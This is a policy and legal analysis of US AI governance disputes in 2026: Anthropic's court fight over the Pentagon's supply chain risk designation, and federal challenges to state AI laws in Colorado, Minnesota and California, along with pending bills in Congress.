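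Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave mainly technical reasons in his emails to the Pentagon. He did not think Claude could reliably carry out lethal attacks without human control, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI enables a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written for, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He made similar points publicly in a long essay in January and an interview with The New York Times in February.

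On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and the military's partners. Alternatively, he might force it to provide Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat Claude as either a danger to the military or essential to it. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

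### The ban and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" that was trying to dictate how the military fights. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, his statement would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer that supplies the military from using Claude to write its advertisements. The Treasury, the State Department, GSA and other agencies began to cut off access within days, some the same evening.

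The paperwork came afterward. On March 2 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote a four-page memo on the risk. He had also been negotiating the contract with Amodei. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

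In his memo, Michael accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations and of behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and claimed that it could alter or disable its model. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked the executive's questions to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the contractor's use of Claude.

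### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth used two laws that let the government keep risky technology out of its systems. Congress wrote the older one because it feared that foreign spies would hide malicious code in military equipment.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
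| The harm | Sabotaging a system, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise "subverting" it | Sabotaging a product, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise "manipulating" it |
| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude a company from its national security systems, as contractor or subcontractor | Exclude a product from its information systems, including those that contractors run |
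| Warning to the company | Not required by the statute | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless the need is urgent |
| Where the company can sue | Federal trial court | D.C. Circuit |

Jones Walker, a law firm, traces the split to a separate procurement statute that sends challenges under the 2018 act directly to the D.C. Circuit in Washington. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company has 60 days to file one. No such rule covers the older law, the president's order or Hegseth's post, so Anthropic challenged those in an ordinary lawsuit in San Francisco. It filed both cases on March 9.

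The early rulings went in opposite directions. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction that restored the status quo from before February 27 but still allowed the Pentagon to switch suppliers lawfully. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it heard the case. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes the judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during an active conflict. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News (2026). After that, civilian agencies could use Claude, but contractors could not use it on defense contracts.

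### San Francisco: retaliation and a thin record

Lin gave final judgment without a trial on August 27 and decided nearly everything in Anthropic's favor. She found first that the government had punished the company for its speech. The First Amendment protected Amodei's statements about military AI because they concerned a matter of public interest, and the government did not dispute that its measures would deter an ordinary company from speaking. The remaining question was the government's motive. Hegseth's post had condemned Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo had listed the company's public statements among the reasons its risk level had risen.

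The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. It argued that the refusal must have been the cause, because Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without any penalty. Lin was not persuaded, since the Pentagon had worked under the same restrictions for two years while praising Claude, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. She saw two parallel efforts, a private negotiation that was close to success and a public punishment meant as an example to others. At a hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer declined to say yes or no.

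Second, Lin found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by damaging its reputation and barring it from federal work without warning. With notice, Anthropic could have explained how it delivers its models and shown that Michael was wrong to fear it could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. A deployed model does not change. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they install it. Lin relied partly on a ruling that the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier in favor of the Chinese sensor manufacturer Hesai. That court had held that, without a specific need for urgency, the government must give a company notice and a chance to reply before labeling it a security threat.

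Lin also found that the designation did not fit the statute, because a company that openly insists on its contract terms is not an adversary planning covert sabotage. The law requires the Pentagon to conclude that milder measures are not reasonably available and to explain this to Congress, but its letters to the committees contained no explanation. The Pentagon's own rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who held a different post and was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it.

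Lin described the evidence as "slim". Michael said on March 17 that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation, but a week later he dropped that claim and wrote only about the risk of updates. The government eventually conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. In April it had also begun discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong hacking skills, and news reports said the NSA was already using it. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

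The government won a few points. Lin rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had barely argued it, and dismissed some claims against agencies that had taken no final action. She also did not dispute that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier.

### Washington: a supplier's actions and its motives

The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government on September 25, in case No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) notes that Trump appointed both. Their argument starts from the broader wording of the 2018 act, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function and, in their view, requires no bad motive. They accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior with good intentions,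 but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The majority also used that reading to answer Anthropic's strongest technical evidence, which showed that the company has no remote "kill switch". The majority reasoned that Anthropic reshapes Claude each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". Katsas had raised the same worry in May, when he told the lawyers to set aside kill switches because the model would still be unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

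The judges also accepted the procedure. They found that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. He had skipped the advance notice, but the Pentagon sent its supporting documents on March 19 and he rejected the company's objections on June 3, so in their view an earlier hearing would have changed nothing. On free speech, the majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because the company favored AI regulation.

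Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, an appointee of President George H. W. Bush, dissented. During the May hearing she had called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*. Henderson argued that because "manipulate" follows verbs such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the 2018 act, it should cover only deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat."

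The two courts can both be right about the definitions, since they read different statutes, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. They contradict each other on motive and advance notice, because both were judging the same few days and largely the same memo. The evidence on motive is mixed. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority's view, since he had told Amodei that Anthropic could avoid the designation by signing. But it hardly explains why he and Trump went so far. Getting different contract terms did not require stopping the housing finance agency from using Claude or forbidding contractors from buying it for their offices.

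### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The government has a serious case. The objection that nobody elected the developer carries more weight here than in civilian purchasing, because a restriction that looks reasonable in a negotiation could cause deaths in combat. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If drones attacked a ship too quickly for the crew to approve each shot, and the ship's defenses ran on Claude, the captain might have to phone Anthropic for permission to fire. *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the majority described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

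Trust matters too, because the military cannot tell from a model's code how it will behave. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the D.C. Circuit there was a real prospect that Anthropic would draw new red lines. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. In his view, a company may decline the government's business, but a supplier of something critical should not keep control over its lawful uses. The Pentagon added that it had to deal with contractors that build Claude into their products, which it cannot do just by ending its own purchases.

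Anthropic argues that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship without punishing anybody. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier, and Lin observed that ordinary purchasing rules already let the government keep an excluded company out of most subcontracts. Anthropic's restrictions also contained safety information, like a manufacturer's warning that its parachute is unreliable above a certain altitude. Giving such a warning is not an attempt to command the military, and a buyer that punishes suppliers for warnings will receive fewer of them.

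The government is right that it should not have to buy a product on terms it dislikes, and Anthropic never claimed otherwise. The government's position is weakest on the supply chain risk label. If ordinary training counts as "manipulating" a product, every AI developer is a potential supply chain risk, and the government has conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than its competitors'. Anthropic stood out for its refusal and what it said about that refusal. The weakness in Anthropic's position is that usage restrictions are a poor substitute for law. They last only as long as the company is willing to lose the customer, and another supplier can make them irrelevant. Congress could settle the rules for both disputed uses for every supplier.

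### Which restrictions remain

| Measure | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" in Pentagon AI contracts | Remains Pentagon policy; Anthropic did not challenge it in either case |
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's products | Lin barred the agencies involved from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings between Anthropic and military contractors | Lin struck it down; the government concedes that no statute allowed it |
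| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Lin set it aside |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | In force |

Suppose a company uses Claude in software that schedules repairs for the Navy, in answering customers' emails, and in its work for the Department of Agriculture. Under Hegseth's post, it would have had to give up Claude altogether or stop working for the military. Now it has to remove Claude only from the Navy software.

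On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. It also argues that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier decisions and with Lin's. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected that the full court would probably rehear it, because the court has overturned panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the conflict with Lin's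 judgment gives the court another reason to rehear the case. The designation would stay in force during a rehearing unless the judges suspended it.

The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but the parties agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. There are no reports of an appeal against her August judgment or of a settlement.

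### What developers and contractors did

Within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival at a difficult time for his own company, so the memo is weak evidence of the terms. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns. Under his January policy, any developer that signs a new AI contract with the Pentagon should expect the "any lawful use" clause, whatever safeguards it describes in public.

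Employees of two of those developers, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. Former military leaders and 149 former judges also filed in support of the company. The court's docket lists only one outside brief for the government, from Thayer.

Contractors reacted before any court had ruled. Law firms advised them to reconsider their ties to Anthropic, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with questions and doubts. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its non-military work for the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told Lin that their members faced terminated contracts and did not know what to do about products that Claude had helped to write. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its defense-related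 revenue and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing, but it cited figures from after the March injunction.

The Justice Department later narrowed the designation under the older law. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the courts that contractors could keep using Claude for other customers, and could even use it under a general license to write software for a military system. Those statements reassured contractors in the spring, but Lin has since set aside the designation they concerned. After the September ruling, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the judges had widened the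 meaning of "supply chain risk" and left contractors less certain about where they stand. Suppliers of any product that needs updates could reasonably worry about the same definition.

Hegseth got most of what he wanted inside the Pentagon, though somewhat late. In early March the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. In September its chief technology officer said about 90% of its classified AI work had moved to other suppliers and that he expected the rest to move by the end of the month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

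In June Trump had also signed a memo that requires vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. It addresses the danger that Michael described in March, and it applies to every vendor without labeling any of them a threat. Anthropic can therefore argue that the Pentagon should have tried a milder measure like this first. The Pentagon could reply that a rule does not help a unit whose model has already stopped working. The memo could also complicate safety work, since a developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a military model may have to wait for permission to fix it.

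The episode is mostly discouraging for safety norms. A developer that concludes from its tests that a model is not ready for some military use now risks losing more than the contract if it says so in its terms. It is easier to sign and put the warning in a technical document that commanders may not read. Lin's judgment gives developers some protection, particularly for what they say in public, but the ruling upholding the Pentagon's exclusion governs military contracts under the 2018 act.

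### Reactions abroad

No foreign court or government seems to have relied on the case so far. Foreign courts have little reason to, because both rulings depend on US procurement statutes and the Constitution. Constantin points out that the same dispute could not happen in the EU, where the AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A European developer that refused a military use could rely only on its contract, with no designation to challenge and no AI regulator to support it.

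The case may still influence what foreign governments buy. The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a company that might withhold its model, and they can make the same argument about Washington. In June 2026, in a separate measure, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost access to them overnight. A foreign defense ministry that wants a model for its forces has to consider both the developer's usage policy and the possibility that the US government will order the model suspended. The French developer Mistral is already building models for defense.

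## US states: lawsuits over AI safety and transparency laws

The Trump administration could cut Anthropic off from military contracts on its own authority, but it needs Congress or a court to displace a state's AI law. Congress has not done so, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

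### The task force and its cases

Trump wanted a "minimally burdensome" national standard. He argued that 50 sets of rules are hard on start-ups, that some states push models toward false answers, and that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders. He gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026 to list the laws it considered "onerous". States with laws on that list would become ineligible for part of the remaining federal broadband money, and other agencies were to consider giving grants only to states that promise not to enforce such laws. The Federal Communications Commission would then consider a federal disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state ones.

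The attorney general created the task force in a January 9 memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). It could sue on the grounds that a state law interferes with interstate commerce, is overridden by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The commerce argument is weak, since in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. The argument about federal regulations is also weak, because an agency can override state law only with authority from Congress, which has passed no general AI law. Baker Botts contrasts the task force with airline deregulation and clean air, where Congress itself limited the states. A company's duties under state law don't change until the department sues and a judge agrees.

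The department has appeared in two cases, both brought by Elon Musk's company xAI. The task force does not seem to have filed a suit of its own.

| Case | State law | Federal role | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI v. Weiser (Colorado) | Duty to guard against discrimination by high-risk AI | Joined the suit on April 24 | State replaced the law in May; no ruling on whether it was constitutional |
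| X.AI v. Ellison (Minnesota) | Ban on "nudification" tools | Filed its views on August 18 | Judge twice refused to block the law |
| xAI v. Bonta (California) | Summaries of training data | None reported | Judge refused to block the law; appeal pending |

It is unclear whether the Colorado case was the task force's work. The department did not respond when reporters asked, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), and there is no sign that Commerce had published its list by then. The department's Civil Rights Division, which the memo does not list among the task force's members, helped present the case.

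In November the department set up a second AI group with a different purpose. It coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

### Colorado: a repeal before a ruling

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, was the only state law Trump singled out in the order. It covered AI used in decisions about loans, jobs, insurance and school admissions. Developers and the businesses that used their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", and the businesses also had to run risk management programs and assess each system's impact. The legislature had already delayed the law's start to June 30, 2026 when xAI sued on April 9, relying on the First Amendment and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

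The Justice Department (2026) joined the lawsuit on equal protection grounds. It objected that the law made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, and that it exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Suppose a lender's software approves 60% of applicants from one racial group and 42% from another, although it never sees anyone's race. The department argues that such a law pushes the lender to consider race to close the gap, and that a state may not require this.

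Colorado could reasonably answer that a lender can drop an input that does little to predict repayment but closely correlates with race, such as a postal code, without treating any applicant differently because of race. Federal law has also held employers responsible for unintentional group differences since 1971, so the department's theory would endanger part of federal civil rights law. Justice Antonin Scalia raised that conflict in 2009, and the Supreme Court has never settled it. The department had a stronger objection to the diversity exemption, since the Court struck down racial preferences in college admissions in 2023. However, the exemption covered only the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers, not to choose among them.

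No judge ruled on these claims. On the day the department joined, all three parties asked the court to suspend the deadlines because the legislature might change the law. Three days later a magistrate judge protected companies from penalties for anything they did up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request to block the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law, SB 26-189.

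Colorado's new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, and it relies on transparency, documentation and consumer rights (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The legislature dropped the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programs and the impact assessments, among other requirements (Davis Polk, 2026). For the first three years, a company that breaks the law will get 60 days to fix the problem before the attorney general can act. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027 if the state finishes its rules in time. The attorney general's office filed draft rules on August 11 (Colorado Attorney General's Office, 2026).

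The lawsuit was probably only part of the reason for the repeal. KUNC (2026), a Colorado public radio station, reports that Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law and that five other leading Democrats, including Attorney General Phil Weiser, had pressed for the delay. xAI quoted them in its complaint. The administration got a lighter law but no precedent to use against other states, and the legislators who passed the new law already had doubts about the old one. The new law does not require a company to look for bias before it uses a system, so people in Colorado lost a safety norm, though older laws against discrimination still apply.

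McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* predicts that both xAI and the department will challenge the new law too. But they would find it harder to describe the law's duty to inform people about adverse decisions as a racial preference.

### Minnesota: a ban on a tool

Minnesota's legislature voted 197–1 to ban nudification tools, which use AI to turn photographs of real people into fake nude images. xAI, whose Grok chatbot can generate images, sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect. Fortune (2026) reports that the company does not dispute that the state may stop people from distributing such images without consent. But Minnesota's law goes further and makes providers responsible for what their tools can do, which is unusual among American AI laws.

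The Justice Department told the court that the state ban reaches further than federal law but took no side on whether to suspend it, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*. A 2025 federal law punishes people who publish such images and makes platforms remove them, but leaves the tools legal. The department's caution may reflect Trump's order, which told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety. Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the ban, partly because xAI had waited more than two months after it was enacted to sue. He wrote that a company with a genuine fear of irreparable harm "would have acted more quickly", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

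### How state laws borrow technical standards

Colorado's repeal also removed a link between state law and standards bodies. Under the 2024 Act, a company could measure its risk management program against NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that the European Commission found unsuitable for the EU's AI Act. Following either one also helped a company defend itself if it found and fixed a violation. Other states still have laws that refer to standards in this way.

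| Law | Standards it refers to | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | National and international standards, and industry best practices | Large developers must publish how they use them | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 after amendments | Similar to SB 53 | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework | Helps a company that finds its own violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
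| Montana Right to Compute Act | NIST's framework, an ISO/IEC standard or another recognized framework | Operators of AI-run critical infrastructure must consider them in a risk policy | Passed in 2025 |
| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | Yardstick for risk programs and part of a legal defense | Repealed before it took effect |

SB 53 matters most for the safety of advanced models. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they test for and address catastrophic risks, protect their models from theft, and incorporate standards. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A violation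 can cost up to $1 million.

SB 53 only requires a developer to explain how it uses standards, so a developer could write that it found none suitable. But the law also requires developers to keep the commitments they make. If a developer wrote that it would run its biology trials according to NIST's draft on uplift, California's attorney general could penalize it for skipping the trials. A voluntary federal document that Congress never voted on would then have legal force in California.

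Texas's AI law refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile, so NIST can change what counts as good practice in Texas by editing that profile. Trump has already told NIST to remove references to diversity and misinformation from its main framework. An administration that dislikes state AI laws can therefore alter some of them without suing. Texas also accepts other recognized frameworks, which gives companies an alternative if NIST's text becomes too thin.

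### Training data: xAI's case against California

SB 53 works mainly by making companies publish information. A court ruling on another California law, AB 2013, may decide whether a state can require that. Since January 1, 2026, AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the training data for models released since 2022. The summary must address twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, when the data was collected, whether it includes personal information or copyrighted works, how the developer cleaned it, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Models built only for cybersecurity, aircraft or national security are exempt.

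xAI sued on December 29, 2025 and posted a brief summary the next day. In January it asked Judge Jesus Bernal to suspend the law as it applied to the company. California argued that xAI had no right to sue yet, but would not promise to leave the company alone, so Bernal let the case proceed. On March 4 he refused to suspend the law.

xAI's property argument is that its choice and treatment of data are trade secrets, and that the Fifth Amendment forbids a state to destroy their value without compensation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that AB 2013 contains no exception for trade secrets. According to PPC Land (2026), Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found xAI's claims too abstract. The company had written that developers' datasets overlap and that the differences are valuable, but it never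 said that its own data were unique or its cleaning methods unusual. A plaintiff has to identify a secret precisely enough for a judge to distinguish it from common knowledge.

xAI can repair that gap with evidence, which courts let companies file confidentially. It also has a useful precedent in a 2002 ruling by a federal appeals court in Boston, which struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose the ingredients of each brand. But an ingredient list is much closer to a recipe than a summary that may give the size of datasets in broad ranges.

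The free speech argument came closer to succeeding. The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people to speak as well as to silence them. The limit is stricter for some kinds of speech than others, and the two sides want the appeals court to apply very different tests.

| Test | What California would have to show | Who wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest that no narrower law would serve | xAI |
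| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Applied by Bernal |
| Relaxed review | The required facts are uncontroversial and the duty is not unduly burdensome | California and its supporters |

Bernal chose the middle test because he considered the summaries commercial speech, meaning information that helps buyers choose a product. Someone who wants medical answers, for example, may want to know whether a model learned from medical data. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes his reasons at length. xAI claimed that California was trying to change what its models say by exposing "biases" in their data, but Bernal found that this phrase came from a labor federation that had supported the bill, not from the law.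 He still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that a narrower law would do.

He also rejected the claim that the law is too vague to follow. xAI objected that the legislature never defined "dataset", but xAI had used the word without difficulty throughout its complaint.

Other companies' experience supports California's position on the practical burden of compliance. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by CAIDP, a digital policy group that sides with the state, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are working to comply. The benefit to the public is modest. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that an illustrator can learn where and when a developer got its pictures, but not whether it used a particular drawing. On November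 18, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's decision, and the court had not ruled as of November 28.

### If xAI wins on appeal

A ruling for xAI on trade secrets would have limited effect on transparency laws. California could add a trade secret exception to AB 2013, and SB 53 already lets developers redact secrets from what they publish. A ruling that all such disclosure duties face strict scrutiny would be far more serious. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that it could threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and that even intermediate scrutiny would give companies stronger grounds for lawsuits that delay a law. Ben Rashkovich, whose legal nonprofit filed a brief for California with 28 scholars and civil society groups, thinks the courts will probably favor the state. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes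 another brief supporting the state, which argues that requirements to disclose accurate information about commercial products should face a more lenient test.

The administration also has reason to worry about a broad victory for xAI. Trump's order calls for a federal disclosure standard, which would be subject to the same First Amendment limits as California's law.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, much of which overlaps with what AB 2013 requires, and an American ruling could not release them from that duty. As long as xAI sells new models in Europe, it therefore has to publish some of the information it wants to withhold in California, and Americans could read it even if a court struck down AB 2013. This also weakens xAI's property claim, since information that a company has already published is no longer a trade secret.

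Safety information would be harder to replace if courts struck down the publication duties in SB 53. Under the EU's code of practice, developers send their safety frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office, and publish summaries only where that helps to assess or reduce a risk. European regulators would therefore still see how a developer tests for dangerous capabilities, but American researchers might not. Companies could publish voluntarily, as several did before any law required it.

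### One national rule or many state ones

One argument for uniform rules is that a developer usually releases one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can set the rules for people who never voted there. Another is the cost of complying with different laws. A company would have 15 days to report an accident in California but 72 hours to report the same accident in New York, to a different office and possibly under a different definition. A large developer can hire lawyers for this, but a start-up that sells hiring software may not be able to afford them. The concern crosses party lines. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, cites worries about a patchwork of state laws from Colorado's own governor and attorney general.

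Supporters of state laws can argue that the alternative offered so far has been no rule at all. Forty attorneys general opposed a federal moratorium, according to EPIC, and in September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 asked Congress for a comprehensive framework (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). Many states therefore want federal rules, as long as those rules set requirements of their own and don't just remove state laws.

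State experiments with AI laws have gone fairly well. New York changed the RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely. Colorado's governor had doubts about his state's law, and the state corrected it before it could burden anyone. Differences between state laws are therefore a smaller problem for rules on advanced models, which only a few rich companies build, than for rules on discrimination and consumer protection, which affect thousands of businesses.

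States could still sue AI companies if courts struck down state AI laws. On October 14, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own states' courts, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* describes how they used general laws against unfair and deceptive practices. The eight courts may each define adequate testing differently, whereas under a statute like SB 53, developers at least know in advance what they must publish.

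### The bills in Congress

At a legal conference, the new chief judge of the federal court in San Francisco asked whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave AI to the courts (Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI*). Attorney General Todd Blanche does not want Congress to pass new AI laws, saying "We don't need it", according to Charles (2026), *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*, an article on a conservative news site. His position conflicts with Trump's order, which calls for a national standard from Congress.

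Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm others without being told to. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

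None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Even if one passed, developers would have to satisfy California and New York as well as the federal regulator, so it would not create the single light rule that Trump ordered his advisers to draft.
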